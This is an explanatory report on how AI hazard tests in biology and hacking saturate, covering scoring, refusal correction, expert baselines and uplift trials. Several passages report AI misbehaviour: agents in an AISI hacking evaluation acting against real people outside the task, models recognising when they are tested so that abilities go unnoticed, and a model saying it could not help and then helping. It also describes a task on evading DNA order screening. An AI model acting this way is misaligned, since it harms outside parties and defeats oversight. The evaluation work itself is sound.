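# How tests of dangerous AI capabilities saturate, and how a standing suite could be kept current

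## What shared hazard tests measure and what it means for one to saturate

A hazard test measures whether an AI model has an ability that could help someone cause serious harm, mostly in biology, chemistry or computer hacking. Each test consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. A suite is a set of hazard tests that an organisation runs and reports together. AI developers run suites on new models before release, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent testing groups. Developers use the results to decide what precautions a model needs, under safety frameworks that they publish in advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

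Models have improved so fast that many of these tests no longer distinguish between the strongest models, which evaluators call saturation. A standing suite is a set of tests that an organisation is responsible for maintaining, refreshing and versioning over years, mainly because tests saturate.

Hazard tests measure a model's ability, and separate tests measure how well its safeguards hold. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists each model's chance of being talked past its safeguards on chemical or biological weapons in a single attempt. A model can do well on that measure and still have the underlying ability, which matters if someone later finds a way around the safeguards or steals the model.

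### The tests that developers share

Three kinds of hazard test recur in published results. Virology troubleshooting questions describe a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and ask which of several statements about it are true. The best known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Laboratory-protocol questions give a written procedure that contains a mistake and ask for the correction. Hacking tests are either capture-the-flag challenges or cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag challenge is a staged puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string, and Cybench, a public collection, holds 40 of them from four competitions. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out an attack with many steps.

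Several developers report the same tests because little else allows comparison. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published biology evaluations of eight companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argue that only such sets allow easy numerical comparison across companies and over time, and that outsiders can at least look at sample questions. They also found that readers rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's private test. Sharing tests takes some organisation. Anthropic, for example, receives the virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large developers use to exchange safety information.

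### How a run produces a score

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on how the evaluator runs and scores it. For example, Anthropic uses the hardest version of the virology test, in which the model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single try, while pass@k counts an item as solved if any of k tries succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance on each independent try, its expected pass@k is 1 − 0.9^k, or 10% for one try, 72% for twelve and 96% for thirty. Evaluators also use consensus@k, which scores the most common answer among k tries. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of company reports, lists pass@5 for long virology tasks,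 pass@12 for capture-the-flag challenges and consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions. Scores from different reports that use different measures can't be compared until someone converts them. Allowing repeated tries can be a fair way to model a patient attacker, who can also try more than once.

Tools and scaffolding matter as much. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run code, search, or check its own work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of software exploitation in which GPT-4 Turbo solved 5% of one class of problem in the original study. After another team built better scaffolding, the model solved 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

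On long tasks the evaluator must also set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may process and produce (a token is a word or a piece of one). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 for runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on one AISI range. A cap of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of those runs and made the model appear weaker.

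The next setting is whether safeguards are on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add external filters that block them. Evaluators who want to measure ability ask for a model that has no filters and has not learned to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such a model "railfree"; others say "helpful-only". On a task about getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol set a record, while the version meant for release refused, so testing only the release version would have put the ability at zero.

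When evaluators cannot get a railfree model, they have to decide what a refusal is worth. Counting it as a wrong answer understates ability. A refusal-corrected score leaves it out:

refusal-corrected score = correct answers ÷ (all items − items declined)

Suppose a model faces 100 items, declines 40 and gets 30 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 30% and its refusal-corrected score is 50%. The corrected score is misleading when the answered items differ from the declined ones, as they probably do in hazard tests, because a model is most likely to decline the most dangerous questions. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two older models had higher corrected scores on a test about high-concern pathogens, but one had declined over 90% of the items and the other 35%. GPT-5.5 also often said it could not help with a set of protein-design tasks and then provided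 much of what they required. The evaluators' corrected score excluded any work that came after a refusal.

An expert baseline is the score human specialists get on the same items under stated conditions, which matter when interpreting it. Virologists averaged 22.1% on the virology test, with internet access and on questions in their own specialities. Experts often answer only part of a test. On one SecureBio biology test, GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist except one, who had answered just two questions.

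Small choices of this kind can add up to different scores for the same model without either being wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical document published with the model) reports a score of 0.82 on Cybench with one attempt per challenge. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 0.89 for Opus 4.5 on 35 of the 40 challenges.

### Three events called saturation

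*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences in its scores can no longer separate models of different ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test losing its ability to tell models apart as it loses headroom, the gap between its difficulty and what the best current model can do. Here, saturation without a qualifier means this loss of ability to tell models apart. But people writing about hazard tests use the word for three events that need separate names.

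Ceiling saturation happens when scores approach the highest attainable mark. That mark may be below 100%, because a faulty answer key can mark a correct answer wrong. A test can reach its ceiling within one model generation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, had scored 78.5%. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a companion test, so the hacking suite as a whole still had room for higher scores.

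A test reaches expert saturation when a model outscores every human specialist who took it. The virology test reached this point in early 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on its 322 questions, above all the experts, and SecureBio noted that one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already done the same. Models could still gain nearly half the marks, but readers would have no human expert's score to compare those gains with.

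A test reaches rule-out saturation when its scores can no longer support the claim that a model lacks the ability being tested. This depends on a threshold chosen beforehand, so it can happen at a middling score. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model solved 21 of 45 problems (47%) on a software-engineering test with a 50% threshold, and describes this as just below saturation. On a suite of AI research tasks, the model scored 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6, so the suite could no longer serve as simple reassurance.

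The virology test appears to have gone through these events in reverse order. Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average of 22.1%, and by June 2025 Ho and Berg were discussing models that had beaten the expert baseline. The test passed expert saturation the following spring. In June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on it, still far from the ceiling, so the whole sequence looks likely to take years. The senses of saturation are easy to confuse. Ho and Berg's article names the virology test as the exception among saturated biology benchmarks in one place, and in another calls the public ones "essentially entirely saturated".

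### Why a fail reassures and a pass does not settle the matter

Rule-out saturation matters most for safety decisions because a hazard test gives clearer evidence when a model fails than when it passes. If helping a novice make a weapon requires, among other things, the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work, then a model that cannot troubleshoot cannot give that help. A model that can troubleshoot has met only one of many requirements, and a written test does not measure others such as hands-on skill, equipment and materials. Ho and Berg wrote in 2025 that poor results are a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while good results are highly ambiguous.

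Anthropic's procedure has the same asymmetry. If a model scores below the threshold on a rule-out evaluation, the company concludes that the model lacks the ability of concern. A score above the threshold means only that the evaluation can no longer support that conclusion. A rule-in evaluation sets a higher bar and looks for consistent success on tasks that would show a dangerous ability, and even then the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision based on all the evidence. For its long virology tasks, the company treats scores below 50% as ruling the ability out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as calling for more testing.

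For some years, developers relied on this inference mainly when models failed the tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the industry's implicit argument as safety through incompetence: a model that cannot do dangerous things is safe to release. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation non-profit METR, told the publication that benchmarks were saturating at an increasing rate. Once a model passes, developers can write a harder test and hope the model fails it, so the tests get harder with each generation. They can also accept that the old argument no longer holds and add safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it said that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year for the same reason.

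OpenAI reported that its o3 model was close to saturating one biology test and matched or beat the experts on the other three, but judged the model to be only on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that these results do not rule out that o3 can give such help, and that OpenAI never explained what result would have changed its judgment.

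Taking reassurance from a low score has weak points too. It assumes that the tested skill is necessary for causing harm, and that the score reflects the model and not the evaluator's effort. Barnett and Thiergart think the second assumption is unsafe in general. They argue that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but no number of failures sets an upper limit, because better scaffolding or further training may bring out what a test missed. Their 5% and 71% figures illustrate this. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A failure on a hard test is therefore reassuring to the extent that competent people tried hard to get a pass, with safeguards off and a generous budget. Failure is still useful evidence, since an attacker with fewer resources than the evaluators would probably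 fail too.

### Fixed tests and living ones

A fixed test never changes its items, so its scores stay comparable from year to year, but its headroom can only shrink. It also grows more exposed to contamination, the presence of items or their answers in a model's training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability. A living test changes its items as models improve. It keeps its headroom and is harder to memorise, but a score of 60% on the new version may not mean what it meant on the old one, so its maintainers have to convert between the two. One tool for this is item response theory, a statistical model that places test-takers and items on a single scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* observes that continual updates have difficulty keeping pace with models because writing and verifying tasks takes time and money.

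Hazard tests are harder to maintain than, say, mathematics tests because some of their content would be dangerous to publish. SecureBio withholds material it judges hazardous and keeps some tasks entirely private, which also guards against contamination. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they never see, and Ho and Berg complain that outsiders often cannot tell what a private test measures.

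Few people are qualified to write or check the test items. SecureBio's World Class Biology test has 96 questions on knowledge held by only a handful of specialists, who have to supply both the questions and the human scores. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it had human expert baselines for only some of the tasks in its bioinformatics test.

Decisions also depend on the results, so revising a test can change a decision. When a model scores 0.604 and the threshold is 0.6, replacing a few tasks could move it below the threshold. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer the version that gives the lower score, so Ho and Berg suggest placing more trust in biology tests that third parties run. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic now puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, another outside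 summary of the Mythos Preview card.

Running the tests can be hazardous too. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people outside the task. AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring AISI added before resuming most of them around 1 October.

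## How the biology tests filled up, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 AI models scored below human experts on most public biology tests, but by mid-2025 they outscored the experts on most of them. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's testing work, called many of the tests "pretty much saturated". Test writers replaced the saturated tests with harder questions, then with tasks that a model has to carry out using software, and most recently with research problems whose answers nobody has published.

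### WMDP and LAB-Bench

Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that three public tests came up most often in developers' biology evaluations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the oldest, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its first release had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, and cost over $200,000 to develop, or about $48 a question. Academics and consultants first wrote threat models, which describe how an AI model might help an attacker at each stage, and then wrote questions that such an attacker would face. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

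Because the set was going to be public, it could not contain dangerous information, so the writers asked about related knowledge that comes before the dangerous part, sits beside it or forms one component of it. Specialists flagged sensitive questions for removal, two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export-control rules. The team kept the 122 sensitive biology questions it removed as a private set. Two open models each scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. That supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the sensitive ones, though results from two models are limited evidence.

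WMDP left little room for improvement from the start. In the 2024 paper, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3%. Guessing gives 25%, so Yi-34B was already about two-thirds of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Li and colleagues warned that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may lack the reasoning to put the knowledge together. They also designed the set to test methods that make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg suspect this is why many of the questions read like a science quiz.

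LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in July 2024, tests whether a model would be a useful assistant in a biology laboratory. In its ProtocolQA part, the model must find an error planted in a published procedure. Its CloningScenarios part covers molecular cloning, the joining and copying of pieces of DNA. Ho and Berg doubt that the planted errors resemble the ones people make in practice, and they point out that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

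By June 2025 Ho and Berg counted both WMDP and LAB-Bench as largely full. That verdict depends on the format and on which questions an evaluator picks. OpenAI turned ProtocolQA into open-ended questions, and in 2026 it reported a score of 43.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex, against an expert baseline of 54%. Without answer options, a model has to find both the error and the fix by itself, so scores on the same material again had some room to rise. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got only 60.5% from a model working alone on the LAB-Bench questions they chose, even though their models came from the same months in which Ho and Berg called the test full.

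Much of Ho and Berg's data came from Lennart Justen's 2025 study, *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*. Justen found that the best scores on some tests, including WMDP's biology questions, levelled off well below 100%. Faulty items are a likely cause when successive models improve on other tests but stop at the same score on one. If the answer key were wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that knew everything would score about 90%. RAND later examined this more closely by analysing biology benchmarks item by item.

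### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover textbook knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down, and image interpretation. The writers aimed for questions whose answers nobody could find online. They chose methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it targets know-how that matters for producing animal viruses.

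The experts averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, partly because of the all-or-nothing scoring rule. Suppose each question had five statements, and a test-taker judged each one correctly with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance of getting the whole question right would be p to the fifth power, so a score of 22.1% would correspond to a p of about 0.74, 43.8% to about 0.85, and 52.0% to about 0.88. These values are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and errors within a question probably go together, but they help explain how a model can judge most statements correctly and still score near 50%. The experts also had limited time. Zhang and colleagues report that experts on tests of this type had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

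OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the test came out, and according to Cai that model matched the median virologist. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions in their own fields. Later gains were smaller. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a secondary tracker, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 48%. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release GPT-5.5 a year after o3, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in June 2026. Scores rose roughly ten points in those fourteen months, and models still miss nearly half the marks.

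Some reported scores for xAI's models are higher. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a leaderboard with a single entry, lists 61.0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, and an aggregator lists 67.4% for Grok 4.6. If xAI had obtained these scores under SecureBio's conditions, Grok 4.1 would have beaten GPT-5.5 by nine points, yet SecureBio ranked GPT-5.5 above every model it had tested. The xAI scores plausibly come from a different question set. SecureBio publishes separate results for the full test with images and for a text-only subset, and LLM Stats describes the test as a text benchmark. xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 also lists two tests with similar names, VCT and "Biosecurity VCT". The xAI scores are comparable with SecureBio's, or with the experts' 22.1%, only if the questions, the images and the all-or-nothing rule match.

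That card also shows that full tests remain in use. In 2025 Ho and Berg found no published biology evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. By 2026 xAI reported many, including WMDP and multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, the two that Ho and Berg had already called largely full.

### What Anthropic concluded in May 2025

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 is a set of precautions for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied these precautions to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the risk, though it had not concluded that the model had this ability. It called the step precautionary and provisional. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, had not met even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biology.

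Ho and Berg reviewed the evidence behind this decision along with the published evaluations of seven other developers. They thought that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic's decision was largely justified. These judgments are compatible because the tests could neither show nor rule out that ability, and the company had to act before anyone could settle the question.

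They also had trouble interpreting Anthropic's own tests. In one trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model's help. Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times the score of participants who had only the internet. Those participants scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the range. Anthropic was still the most open of the eight developers. It described ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini.

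### SecureBio's later question sets

SecureBio has written three more question sets, all without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that an expert panel picked as essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on a few groups of viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. In World Class Biology, a grader marks free-form answers against lists of points that an answer must and must not contain. The table gives the main scores for these and the other tests. The expert averages for the molecular biology and pathogen tests come from Zhang and colleagues.

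| Test | Date | Model | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology questions | March 2024 | Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | (guessing: 25%) |
| WMDP, biology questions | March 2024 | Yi-34B | 76.3% | (guessing: 25%) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 43.8% | 54% |
| VCT | April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| VCT | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| VCT | June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 22.1% |
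| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, pre-release | 56.2% | 32.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, pre-release | 64.7% | 31.0% |
| World Class Biology | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, pre-release | 53.2% | all but one below the model |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 33% |
| ABC-Bench, laboratory robot | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 20% |
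| ABC-Bench, order screening | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 22% |

SecureBio reports that earlier OpenAI models had already reached the top of the expert ranking on all three newer question sets, but GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to do so on VCT. The images in VCT may partly explain the difference. GPT-5.5 got its highest score on the pathogen test, which covers the most worrying material of the four.

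Refusals make it hard to rank the models on these tests. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but it declined over 90% of the items, and the score covers only the rest. It also outscored GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology test after declining more than half of the items. GPT-5.5 declined almost none on either test.

Scores on World Class Biology depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Three older OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), had higher corrected scores than GPT-5.5, but each had declined about 16% of the items, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.5. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.5 scores about 51% on the whole test, ahead of GPT-5.4 at about 48% and GPT-5.2 at about 47%. GPT-5.2 Pro stays slightly ahead at about 53%, though its original score has an uncertainty of nearly four points. The corrected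 scores alone might therefore lead a reader to conclude that OpenAI's newest model knew less than its predecessors.

SecureBio also had three biologists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience talk to GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. In one exchange, they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the biologists pointed it out. Conversations like these can reveal abilities that a fixed question set does not cover, but they do not produce scores that can be compared from year to year.

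### Tests in which the model does the work

A model that answers questions well may still fail at a task with many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's attempt to test this directly. The three tasks are designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. The model uses software tools, and a program scores its output against fixed criteria, with partial credit. Anthropic and OpenAI have used these tasks in their model cards since 2025.

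Two of the three tasks saturated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 96% on fragment design and 51% on the robot task. In the 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the robot task perfectly in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks on the fragment-design items it agreed to attempt. Both tasks use methods that textbooks and manuals describe in detail.

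The screening task has no published method to copy, and models did worst on it, so scores still have room to rise. But it gives no score for several of the strongest models, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every item. Claude Opus 4 refused 90%. These models refused even though the test writers had worded the task to hide its purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models, which anyone can download, hardly refused at all. An evaluator who can't test versions without safeguards therefore learns most about the models that refuse least, which is some evidence about risk but makes it impossible to compare developers.

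Every model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. The expert baseline is weaker than might be expected from the 175 hours of work that went into it. Nine to thirteen biologists with programming experience attempted each task, for $200 and with a five-hour limit. Liu and colleagues think they could have done better. The tasks required them to write code, whereas biologists would normally use a dedicated design program or do the work by hand, and several participants lost marks through coding errors.

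The experts also worked from an earlier version of the instructions than the models did. That version contained more hints, which had helped older models, but newer ones did better with a simpler prompt. For the robot task, the evaluators changed the setup and gave the models a copy of a kit manual that the models' web tool could not fetch. These were sensible improvements, but they mean the models and the experts were scored on different versions of the test.

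One result suggests that the robot task measures a real laboratory skill. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write code for a physical laboratory robot, while a person loaded the code and passed back any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA. The model did better than in simulation, probably because in simulation it did not always check its work thoroughly.

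GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three ABC-Bench tasks but set no records. It partly or wholly refused 23% of the screening items, though it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. A companion suite, ABLE, has nine tasks on using biological AI tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold 3, to design proteins. GPT-5.5's refusals made those results hard to interpret too. It stated a refusal in every run of the planning task, which left no runs to include in the corrected score. SecureBio has expert baselines for only three of the nine tasks.

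### The tests in the GPT-6.2 system card

Cai ended the December 2025 talk by saying that tests beyond human expert level would need new tools. OpenAI tried several such tests on GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, a November blog post (Turner, 2026), quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them.

Bio-Probe gives a model the background and hypothesis of an experiment and asks for the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made them public. This avoids two problems of the older tests, because the answers cannot be in the training data and the answer key comes from experiments rather than agreement among experts. But if each result gives one yes-or-no prediction, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 11 percentage points,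 so only large differences between models would show up. The items also expire when the academics publish, since later models could be trained on the results.

In EUREKA-Bench, a model must invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein will be. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy on data the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. An outside company, Sequitur Research, ran a third test in a simulated laboratory, where the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of work on harmless organisms without guidance, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for a worrying result on this third test. Without one, nobody can use the test to rule a risk in or out, however much room scores have left to rise.

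OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without guardrails, using short, open-ended prompts like those someone without special knowledge might write. They judged the model weak at combining known biology into new scenarios. This finding was unusual for 2026, when models mostly scored above experts on written tests. It rests on the opinions of two people who shared no details outside the testing group, so outsiders cannot check it.

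### High scores and what novices can do

High scores are worrying mainly because a model might help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. In 2025, Ho and Berg described sceptics' objections that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that people learn only by practice, and that it needs equipment and premises that are hard to get unnoticed. They thought that answering the first objection would probably require wet-lab trials, in which people do physical laboratory work.

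*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks, with goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters, and the researchers chose them partly for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios.

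Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore compatible with no benefit and with more than a doubling, but it makes a fivefold effect very unlikely.

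Smaller outcomes mostly favoured the group with AI models. They succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, all except the last step of assembling DNA. Models had already done very well on CloningScenarios, which covers a similar subject, but in the trial they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. People with AI models asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to choose the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

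Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including VCT and the molecular biology and pathogen tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models scored 27.7% on VCT, against 5.1% for novices with the internet alone and 22.2% for the experts. Novices with AI models beat the experts on the pathogen test, 41.3% to 31.0%, but not on the molecular biology test. Only ten people took the written tests, and they knew which condition they were in. On one long virology task, where everyone received the key research paper, the AI models gave no advantage.

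The headline figure of 4.16, for how much more accurate novices were with AI models, appears to be an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 5% success rate means odds of 0.053, and multiplying those by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a success rate of about 18%. That agrees with the rise from about 5% to over 17% that Zhang and colleagues report, which makes people with AI models about three and a half times as accurate. Hong and colleagues' 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, so it should be compared with roughly 3.5 rather than 4.16.

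Both studies used models from the same few months, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models explain little of that gap. The tasks explain more of it, because a participant can finish a written question by copying a model's correct answer, but still has to keep cells alive after reading correct instructions for growing them. Novices also didn't get as much out of the models as they could have. On most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the people it was helping. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI models never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

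Hong and colleagues add that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A high VCT score is therefore good evidence that a model can help someone who already asks questions like a virologist, but weaker evidence that it can help a beginner. Few beginners would have the eight weeks, equipped laboratory and free supplies that the trial provided, but a determined one might keep trying for longer and use better models.

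Ho and Berg suggested repeating studies like this at regular intervals, for example every six months, since running one for every new model would be expensive. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished on 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. By then, developers had replaced most of the models in the trial.

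## How the hacking tests filled up, 2024 to 2026

A high score on a hacking test is fewer steps from real harm than a high score on a biology test, because a model with access to a computer can carry out an attack itself, while laboratory instructions need a person to follow them. Hacking tests also filled up faster than biology tests. In 2024 the best model solved 7 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, and by April 2026 two of Anthropic's models had solved every challenge the company ran. Test writers moved from single puzzles to known flaws in real software, then to simulated company networks, and most recently to up-to-date products in which nobody has planted a weakness. The table gives an earlier and a later result for each test.

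| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 17.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 100%, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview (2026, 35 of the 40 challenges) |
| AISI expert-level tasks | none solved before April 2025 | 73%, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| CyberGym | 66.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.1%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| ExploitBench | 78.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100%, GPT-6 Astra |
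| ExploitBench, rebuilt from recent flaws | | 39.0%, GPT-6 Astra |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 6 of 10 runs, newer version of the same model (May 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | not solved, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 runs, newer version (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | not solved, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-6 Astra; 12 of 12, GPT-6.2 Astra |
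| CyScenarioBench | 27%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59%, GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226, GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 of 226, GPT-6 Astra |

### Single challenges

Cybench, from Stanford University, took its challenges from competitions, where the time human teams needed had already shown how hard each one was. The first team to solve the hardest challenge took almost 25 hours. In the Stanford team's 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the challenges without hints, and GPT-4o solved 12.5%. The models solved only challenges that had taken the first human team 11 minutes or less.

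Anthropic ran 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.89, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 1.00. A perfect score on those 35 means at least 87.5% on the full set, so the uncertainty from the missing five is small compared with the climb from 17.5%. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer gives enough information about what the strongest models can do. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied on it, although Mythos Preview did clearly better on other hacking tests.

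Models were catching up with human competitors in live events too. In one of the hardest hacking competitions of 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world.

The research organisation RAND ran the same hacking challenges first with people and then with AI agents. In the first study, participants had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. They generally struggled, and even technically skilled participants found the harder challenges very difficult. The AI help made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge,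 and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

RAND's second study used newer models and also let the agent run commands itself, whereas the earlier chatbots had only given advice, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The researchers also ran the agents themselves instead of repeating the trial with novices, so they inferred, rather than tested, that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do these tasks. The inference seems fairly safe, because the person running the agent had so little to do.

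Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had made on the same target. Evaluators who don't restore the target between runs can credit a model with work that another model did.

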